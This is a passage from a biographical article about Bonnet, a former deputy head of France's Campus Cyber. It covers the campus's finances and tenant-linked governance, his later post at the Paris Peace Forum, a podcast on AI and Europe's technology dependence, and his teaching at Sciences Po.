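Bonnet had also spoken of a network of regional campuses and of contacts in the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Israel. By July 2026 the network had added Occitanie, Grand Est and Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes and had its first joint programme. Denmark and Armenia had signed cooperation agreements aimed at creating their own campuses, and a German company had moved into the tower.

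The finances are the weakest part. Rents supply about three quarters of the company's funding, according to Paquette and Rees, and the management says the campus lost tenants in the first half of 2025. Paquette and Rees (2026) reported in November, in *Présidentielle 2027*, that the company made a loss in 2025. The lost rent is a likely but unproven cause. Responsibility is hard to assign because Van Den Berghe was president until June and Célestin-Urbain for the rest of the year. Tenants who left in the spring had presumably decided to go under the old management, but the new management controlled spending in the second half.

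By 30 June 2026, the area let had recovered to above its 2025 level. Then Thales declined to rent the extra space that its permanent seat required, and lost the seat. Célestin-Urbain replied that the group still took part in the governance through the colleges and remained committed to several projects. Sopra Steria kept its seat by signing for another 645 square metres in July. The founders had tied the company's governance so closely to its rents that the campus lost a director from one of the country's largest defence groups over a decision about office space. Paquette and Rees add that the campus's future will depend on the support of whoever wins the 2027 presidential election.

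None of this can be credited to or blamed on Bonnet in particular. He was the second-ranking executive for much of the period and explained the programme in public, but no known document attributes a lease, a budget or a working group to him.

### After Campus Cyber

CYBERSEC Forum still introduced Bonnet as deputy chief executive of Campus Cyber at its 2024 conference. He had left by 2 February 2026, when the Paris Peace Forum, an organisation that brings governments, companies and charities together on international problems, released a podcast episode on governing AI with Bonnet as one of the two guests. Paris Peace Forum's *From sovereignty to cognitive warfare* (2026) describes him as the organisation's deputy director of political initiatives and a former deputy head of Campus Cyber. It is not established whether he left Campus Cyber before Van Den Berghe, with him or after Poulain's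 appointment.

The episode is also his most recent known contribution on AI. He and Asma Mhalla, a political scientist who studies the geopolitics of technology, discussed Europe's dependence on foreign technology and the use of AI to manipulate opinion. The Forum advertised it with the remark that on technology, AI and social media "Europe has no doctrine, as it spends its time reacting", but did not say which guest had made it. Bonnet had told audiences something similar about Europe's digital lag in 2017, but that is not enough to attribute the remark to him.

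Bonnet's Thinkers360 profile was out of date in May 2026. It still gave his old post at Campus Cyber, three months after the Forum had introduced him with a new one. It also lists an episode of the same podcast, "60' Diplo", from 2 December 2025, as though he had taken part. *Launching Season 2 of our Podcast* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) names the guests as Van Den Berghe, the media founder Yasmine Douadi and Pablo Rice, who runs the Forum's programme on cyberspace and emerging technologies. Bonnet may have helped to arrange the episode with Van Den Berghe, his former president, but he was not an announced guest, and the listing cannot show what job he held that month.

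Bonnet may have been at the Forum only briefly. *The Permanent Secretariat*, the Paris Peace Forum's staff list as of 3 November 2026, does not include him or Adrien Abecassis, who was director of policy initiatives in July, when the Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched a network to collect evidence on the misuse of AI in cyberspace. The Forum had a new director general by then, Franck Paris, so both men may have left in a reorganisation, or the list may be incomplete. Bonnet's present post is not established, and the last dated evidence of one is the podcast of February 2026. The announcement of the network quotes Abecassis and does not mention Bonnet, so there is no basis for crediting him with it.

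Alongside these jobs he has taught at Sciences Po, the Paris university that trains many of France's politicians and senior officials. His subject is the technological, political and human challenges of digital security, according to the biography AMUSEC used for his talk at Aix-Marseille University. He was already teaching there at the time of his interview in The Innovator and, according to CYBERSEC Forum, was still doing so in 2024. It is unclear from his biographies when he began or whether he held a permanent position.
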